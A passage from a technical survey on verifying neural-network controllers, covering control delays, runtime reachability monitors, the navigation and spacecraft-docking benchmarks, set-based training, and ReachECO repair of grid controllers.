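Kochdumper and colleagues already treat the held input as a state in the extended system they use within each period, so step 4 only has to preserve it past the sampling instant. In Clavière and colleagues' aircraft analysis, commands take effect one sample later, which is the special case d = h. Longer delays require keeping several old commands, and if the delay varies, the tool must also cover every possible switching time.

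For the steering example, the heading at the next sample is

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − 8(h − d)·θ(k) − 8d·θ(k−1)

The table gives our own calculation of the long-run average factor by which the uncertainty changes per period, with h = 0.1 seconds. In the last column, the tool keeps a range for the old command but discards how that command depends on the state.

| Delay d | Link to the old command kept | Link forgotten |
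|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 s | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 s | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 s | 0.89 | 1.52 |

The loop is stable in every row. If the tool does not track the link, its enclosure stops shrinking at a delay of half a period and grows rapidly at a full period. Ignoring the delay would be worse, because the tool would report a factor of 0.20 for a loop that settles much more slowly than that.

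Late commands happened to help in the single-pendulum example, but here they make the controller overcorrect.

### What recent proofs cover

Work from 2025 proves properties of neural controllers with irregular samples or delays, but for restricted kinds of plants.

Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications*, send the network a new state only when a rule is met, for instance when the state has moved far enough from the last one sent. This reduces communication, and the irregular timing follows a known rule, unlike jitter. The plant is a linear discrete-time system with a bounded uncertain part. They derive conditions under which the loop settles at its target, and an ellipsoid of starting states from which it does. They prove stability but do not compute a flowpipe between samples.

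*Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (Montazeri and Siami, 2025) proves stability for constant delays of any length. The proof requires a linear plant with continuous feedback, and quantities that start non-negative must stay non-negative. The delayed effects in the plant must therefore be at least as strong as the network's correction, so that a late correction cannot push a quantity below zero. In the paper's example, the plant's delayed coefficients are 3 and the network's strongest correction is −3, which just meets the condition.

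The steering example does not meet this condition because it has no undelayed term to offset the delayed correction. With continuous feedback, θ'(t) = −8·θ(t − d) becomes unstable at delays above about 0.2 seconds, so no proof for arbitrary delays can exist for this loop.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, prove safety rather than stability. They model a car in a single highway lane, with cars ahead or behind, and show that it never collides, even if its reaction time and braking force vary. They also found inconsistencies between the case study's specification and its simulator, and uncovered numerous counterexamples while trying to fix them.

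None of these results provides flowpipes for a general nonlinear plant with jitter or delay.

### Checking while the robot drives

A tool can also run during operation, when the robot's approximate position and the nearby obstacles are known. The tool then has to analyse only a small set of states over a short time, but it must finish before the result is out of date.

In *Case Study*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tested this with POLAR-Express on a simulated Turtlebot, a small two-wheeled robot with a lidar. They ran the simulator on a laptop, so their results do not include real sensor or motor faults. A network with two layers of 64 ReLUs, trained on 100 demonstrations without obstacles, steers the robot through a left turn. They then placed obstacles in the robot's path.

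Every 0.2 seconds, POLAR-Express computes a region that contains the robot's possible future positions under the network's control. If the region touches an obstacle, a backup controller takes over and steers the robot counterclockwise around it. The checks continue, and the network resumes control once the region no longer touches an obstacle. The table shows how looking further ahead affects the use of the backup controller. We calculated the total times from the other two rows.

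| Steps looked ahead | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time under the backup (s) | 20.97 | 22.37 | 25.19 | 28.99 |
| Share of the run | 26.97% | 27.94% | 30.6% | 32.46% |
| Total time (s) | 78 | 80 | 82 | 89 |

A longer look-ahead detects obstacles earlier and has a looser enclosure, and both make the robot use the backup more often. It also takes longer to compute. With 10 steps, the average check took less than 0.2 seconds for Taylor models up to degree 3. With 15 steps, the average was apparently 0.26 seconds, so the result came after the next check was due. At its top speed of 0.22 m/s, the robot moves almost 6 centimetres in that time. Even an average below 0.2 seconds does not guarantee that every check finishes on time.

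To guarantee safety, the check would have to start from a set that contains the robot's true state and cover the robot's motion until the next decision takes effect. The backup would also have to be safe from every state the robot could reach by then. Yang and colleagues start from the single estimated state and assume that the backup is safe, though they note that it could lead the robot into states from which the network cannot recover.

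Other work supplies some of these parts. Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the state from noisy measurements. These bounds could serve as the starting set. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* starts from an estimate with an error bound and uses reachable sets to choose between plans. Its experiments include a real robot that pushes a T-shaped object.

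Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, test a monitor on a real F1/10 car. The monitor takes the controller's current command, computes where it could lead over a short time, and switches to a safety controller if a collision is possible. Because it doesn't analyse the network, it works with any controller, however large. But the network would normally change its command at the next sample, and after that the computed set no longer describes what the car would do under the network.

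A monitor that locates obstacles by lidar is also affected by the lidar's faults. If a wall reflects the rays away from the sensor, the wall is missing from the monitor's map too, and the check can pass just before a crash.

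## Navigation robot and spacecraft docking: how the trained network and the specification affect the proof

Whether a proof succeeds depends on the tool, the network's training, and how much margin the specification leaves. The competition's navigation benchmark has two networks of equal size for the same task, and the one trained on sets of states is much easier to verify. In the spacecraft docking benchmark, some starting states are already at 98 percent of the speed limit, and no competition tool has proved the specification for the full starting set.

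### One task, two networks

The navigation robot has the unicycle's equations of motion, without the disturbance. Its position is (x, y), and the network's two outputs set how fast its heading and speed change. Both outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the network updates them every 0.2 seconds. The robot starts at rest with heading 0, and x and y each start between 2.9 and 3.1. After six seconds, or 30 control periods, x and y must both be between −0.5 and 0.5. An obstacle covers the square from 1 to 2 in both coordinates, on the straight line from start to goal.

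Sasaki and colleagues include this benchmark to compare how training methods affect verification. Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. The "standard" network was trained on individual states by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score), and the "robust" network was trained on sets of states.

| Tool | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
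| CORA | 412 s, with recursive splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 subsets | 22 s, 25 subsets |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result listed | 33 s, 225 subsets |

CORA takes about 180 times as long on the standard network as on the robust one. CROWN-Reach takes only six times as long, but it needs 26 times as many subsets, each measuring 0.005 × 0.0125 instead of 0.04 × 0.04. Its running times understate the difference because it analyses subsets in parallel, and the robust network's 25 subsets occupy fewer than half of the server's 64 cores.

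On the forward Euler version of the benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues also measured shorter times for the robust network: 7.4 seconds against 265 with CORA, and 106 against 865 with CLIPPER. The robust network's advantage therefore doesn't depend on one tool or one model of the plant.

These times may reflect both how tight the enclosures are and which path the robot takes. The robust network may steer the robot past the obstacle at a greater distance or bring it closer to the middle of the goal. An enclosure as loose as the other network's would then be enough for a proof. The published results do not separate the two effects.

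### Training on sets of states

Ordinary training evaluates the network at single states. Adversarial training adds slightly altered states that make the output as bad as possible, but it protects mainly against the kinds of alteration it tries. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) developed a method for classifiers that instead encloses all outputs for a whole set of inputs at every training step.

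*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to controllers. The algorithm trains two networks together, an actor that serves as the controller and a critic that estimates how much reward a command will eventually bring.

1. **Surround the state.** The algorithm replaces the current state by a box of all states within ε of it in each coordinate, written as a zonotope.
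2. **Propagate the box through the actor.** This works layer by layer, as in verification, and encloses every command that the actor can give for a state in the box.
3. **Act on the centre.** The simulated environment receives only the command at the centre of this set, with some random variation for exploration. It returns a reward and the next state.
4. **Train the critic.** The critic's output is also a set, with centre c. If y is the target value, the loss is ½(c − y)² + (η/ε)·ln(width), where η sets the weight of the penalty on width.
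5. **Train the actor.** The centre of the command set moves towards commands with a higher estimated reward, as in ordinary training. At the same time, a penalty shrinks the set of commands and the set of estimated rewards.
6. **Differentiate through the set operations.** Every operation that builds the enclosure is a formula in the network's weights. The chain rule therefore shows how each weight affects both the centre and the width.

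For example, suppose the critic's output ranges from 1.5 to 2.5, the target is 1.5, and η/ε is 0.1. The first term of the loss pulls the whole set down with strength 0.5, and the penalty pulls both ends towards the centre with strength 0.2. The total downward pull is 0.7 at the upper end and 0.3 at the lower end, so the set moves towards the target and gets narrower.

Koller and colleagues call this collection a gradient set because each possible output has its own gradient. Earlier methods, such as interval bound propagation, also enclose the outputs during training but use only the gradient at the worst output.

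*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the same training to a network that is part of the safety proof. A barrier certificate is a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Training with a loss computed at only finitely many points cannot guarantee this separation.

### Why a flatter network is easier to enclose

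A network's local slope is the rate at which its output changes with the state. A region where this slope is steep can make the enclosure much wider even if it hardly affects the robot's behaviour.

To see this, take the plant x' = u with a control period of 0.2 seconds and states between −0.1 and 0.1. The flat controller is u = −x. The steep one is

u = −x − 5·max(0, x) + 5·max(0, x − 0.01)

Its slope is −6 between 0 and 0.01 and −1 everywhere else, and its output differs from the flat controller's by at most 0.05. Both controllers bring the state to zero. The table gives half-widths after one control period, computed by keeping the linear relation between state and input and enclosing each ReLU in a parallelogram, as zonotope tools do.

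| | Flat controller | Steep controller |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, true | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Commands, computed | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Next state, true | 0.08 | 0.075 |
| Next state, computed | 0.08 | 0.125 |

The steep controller's true set is slightly smaller, but its enclosure widens by a quarter in one period. At that rate, the enclosure would be about 800 times as wide after 30 periods.

The excess comes from the two ReLUs, whose inputs can change sign within the set. Each ReLU's error is proportional to the width of the set and to the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. These errors add up, even though the two ReLU terms nearly cancel in the true output outside the steep stretch. Smaller weights reduce the error at every sample, which also keeps the state set narrower for the next sample.

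Set-based training penalises the computed width of the commands, which here is 0.37 although the true width is 0.1, so it removes steep stretches of this kind even where the true width is small. Splitting the set at 0 and 0.01 also removes the excess width, because neither ReLU then changes sign within a piece and the enclosure of each piece is exact. A tool has to repeat such splits wherever the network bends, which probably explains why the standard navigation network needs so many subsets.

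A network can also become too flat. If it always gives the same command, its output width is zero, but it cannot correct any deviation. The weight η therefore has to balance a narrow output against good control.

### What the training costs

Wendl and colleagues report that several verification tools could handle input perturbations up to nine times as large as with ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the guaranteed worst-case performance also improved. Koller and colleagues say their networks perform competitively with those trained by other robust methods. They warn that training with loose interval bounds can restrict a network too much and make it perform poorly, which is one reason they use zonotopes.

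Sasaki and colleagues report no rewards or path lengths for the two navigation networks, so the benchmark shows how much easier the proof becomes but not whether the robot drives worse.

Set-based training penalises the network's output for one state at a time, without following the plant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, which also introduced the graphics-processor tool DiffReach, penalises the enclosure of the whole closed loop. The network learns to imitate an existing controller, and the loss has an additional term:

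λ · average of log(1 + V)

Here V is the sum of the enclosure's widths over all state components and time steps, and λ is a weight. Since V depends on the plant, the penalty is strongest where the plant amplifies an uncertain command. The logarithm keeps a few very large enclosures from dominating training.

Early in training, the enclosures can be so large that the penalty gives no useful direction. Training therefore starts with a single time step and gradually lengthens the run while lowering the starting uncertainty to its intended value.

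Tests of the method on a quadrotor and on a robot pushing a T-shaped object used 1,000 random starting sets. The enclosures became much tighter, with "only slight degradation" in prediction or tracking.

Long runs remained difficult. In the extended quadrotor test, many enclosures became infinitely large, and the median finite enclosure had 18.6 times the volume of the sampled states, compared with 1.9 times over the original duration.

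### Docking: a speed limit that depends on distance

In the docking benchmark, a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches a passive one. Its position (x, y) relative to the other craft follows

x'' = 3n²x + 2n·y' + u₁/12
y'' = −2n·x' + u₂/12

where n = 0.001027 radians per second describes the orbit, and u₁ and u₂ are the thrusts. The plant is linear. At the start, the orbital terms contribute less than 0.001 m/s², so the craft moves almost like a free mass with two thrusters. A network with two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons sets the thrusts once per second for 40 seconds.

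Each coordinate starts between 70 and 106 metres and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. The speed limit falls as the craft gets closer:

√(x'² + y'²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n·√(x² + y²)

CORA returned "unknown" after 95 seconds and JuliaReach did so after 7.5 seconds, although simulations suggest that the controller is safe. No result is listed for CROWN-Reach or immrax. In the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, CORA, CLIPPER, CROWN-Reach and immrax all failed on the version discretized with Euler's method too. Acceleration is nearly constant in each period, so Euler's method gives almost exact velocities, and bounding the motion between samples is probably not the main difficulty.

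The competition report contains two explanations for the difficulty. The competition's organisers, Sasaki and colleagues, attribute it to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. CORA's developers write in their part of the report that the simulations seem stable but the reachable set "explodes over time".

### How little room the specification leaves

The margin at the start depends on the lowest limit and the highest starting speed. The limit is lowest at (70, 70), the starting position nearest the other craft, which is 99 metres away. The highest starting speed is 0.28·√2, or about 0.396.

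| Starting velocities | Speed limit at (70, 70) | Highest speed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full range, ±0.28 m/s | 0.403 m/s | 0.396 m/s | 0.007 m/s |
| Halved, ±0.14 m/s | 0.403 m/s | 0.198 m/s | 0.205 m/s |

A thrust of 0.09 newtons in the direction of motion would use up the smaller margin in one second. With the thrusters off, a craft approaching from this corner would exceed the limit after about 11 seconds, because the limit falls faster than the craft slows down. The network therefore has to brake the craft, and the tool has to prove that it does.

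If the tool lost the link between state and thrust, this would be impossible, because the tool would have to include cases where the craft approaches at full speed while its thrusters push it inwards. A push of more than 0.09 newtons would then break the speed limit within the first control period.

The specification's nonlinear form is a smaller obstacle. For a given distance, the permitted velocities form a disc. A tool that handles only linear constraints can replace the disc with a polygon inside it. At the tightest corner, a regular polygon with 17 sides still contains all the starting velocities in any orientation. A wider margin would require far fewer sides.

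The form of the specification also cannot explain an exploding enclosure. CORA computes the reachable set from the plant, the network and the starting set, and checks the speed limit only afterwards, so a linear limit would leave the enclosure just as large. The developers' own explanation is therefore better for CORA. The network is the only nonlinear part of this loop, so the growth presumably begins with the approximation of its 512 tanh neurons.

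The evidence is less clear for JuliaReach. It proves the property if the starting velocities are halved, but halving them both raises the initial margin by a factor of 28 and halves the width of the initial set in two dimensions. Either change could have made the proof succeed.

A simple experiment could separate these effects by dividing each velocity range at zero. This cuts the full starting set into four pieces, each exactly as wide as the set JuliaReach has already handled, but every piece still contains a corner with a margin of 0.007 m/s. If JuliaReach verified all four, the benchmark would be solved and the width would have been the problem. If it failed, the small margin would be the more likely cause. JuliaReach's developers do not report trying this.

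A proof succeeds only if the enclosure's excess over the true set is smaller than the specification's slack, the distance between the true set and the nearest violation. A better tool, splitting or a flatter network can reduce the excess, as in the navigation benchmark. But they can't increase the slack at the start of the docking run, which depends only on the starting set and the speed limit. This slack is so small that an error of 0.008 m/s in the assumed starting velocity could put the craft above the limit, so a proof would have limited value for a real spacecraft.

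### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) prove that three other controllers meet the docking specification from a region that contains the competition's whole starting set. Their proofs cover more than 850 steps, until the craft has docked.

ReachECO uses controllers that divide the state space into a grid of cells and give one fixed command in each. Training still uses gradients, but the finished controller is a logic circuit. As with the rounded aircraft networks, a tool can look up the exact command for every cell. If a proof fails, ReachECO uses the failed analysis to change individual cells.

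1. It encloses the reachable states in boxes, including the times between samples, and cuts the boxes at cell borders.
2. If the motion from a box could enter an unsafe state, it looks for another command that avoids this.
3. If no command helps, the controller has to act earlier. The method goes back one step and looks for a command after which every resulting box still has a safe continuation. It also records states from which no command helps, so that it can avoid them later.
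4. A constraint solver chooses one command per cell that satisfies all the repairs together, preferring commands close to the original ones. If two repairs need different commands in the same cell, the method goes back further.
5. The forward analysis resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends, though it can end without a repair, and that any controller it returns is safe in the model.

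| Docking controller | Safe in simulation before repair | Cells changed | Reward before | Reward after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 3.066 | 3.066 | 0.25 h |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 2.994 | 2.994 | 0.38 h |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 3.003 | 3.060 | 1.09 h |

The repairs did not lower the reward, and the third controller improved. They changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001 percent of the grid. The competition's network has a slightly higher reward of 3.096 and was also safe in every simulation from this region, but it has not been verified.

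These results show that a proof is possible despite the small margin. The second controller passed without any repair, and the grid probably helped, because it removes the error from approximating a network and forces the analysis to use small boxes. This supports the view that loose enclosures cause much of the difficulty with the competition's network, although the controllers differ in other ways too.

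Changing single cells also preserves more of the original behaviour than retraining. On a cruise-control task, retraining a grid controller on the failures changed about 97 percent of its cells before it passed, compared with 8 percent for ReachECO. Both methods were given the states from which a collision was unavoidable. In a smaller version of the task, ReachECO took 163 seconds without this information, 29 seconds when it collected the information during the search, and 3 seconds when it had it from the start.

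The search takes a lot of computation if a controller has to act many steps before a violation. When the cars started up to 100 metres apart, the search had to look at least 11 steps ahead, which was too slow with 11 candidate commands per step. Kresse and colleagues therefore allowed only full braking as a correction.

Kresse and colleagues also tested a robot with the navigation benchmark's equations of motion but a different course with two obstacles. The original controller was safe in 1,000 simulations, but the analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated robot almost never entered some of these cells. They note that the changes there may prevent rare collisions that the simulations missed, or may only compensate for a loose enclosure.
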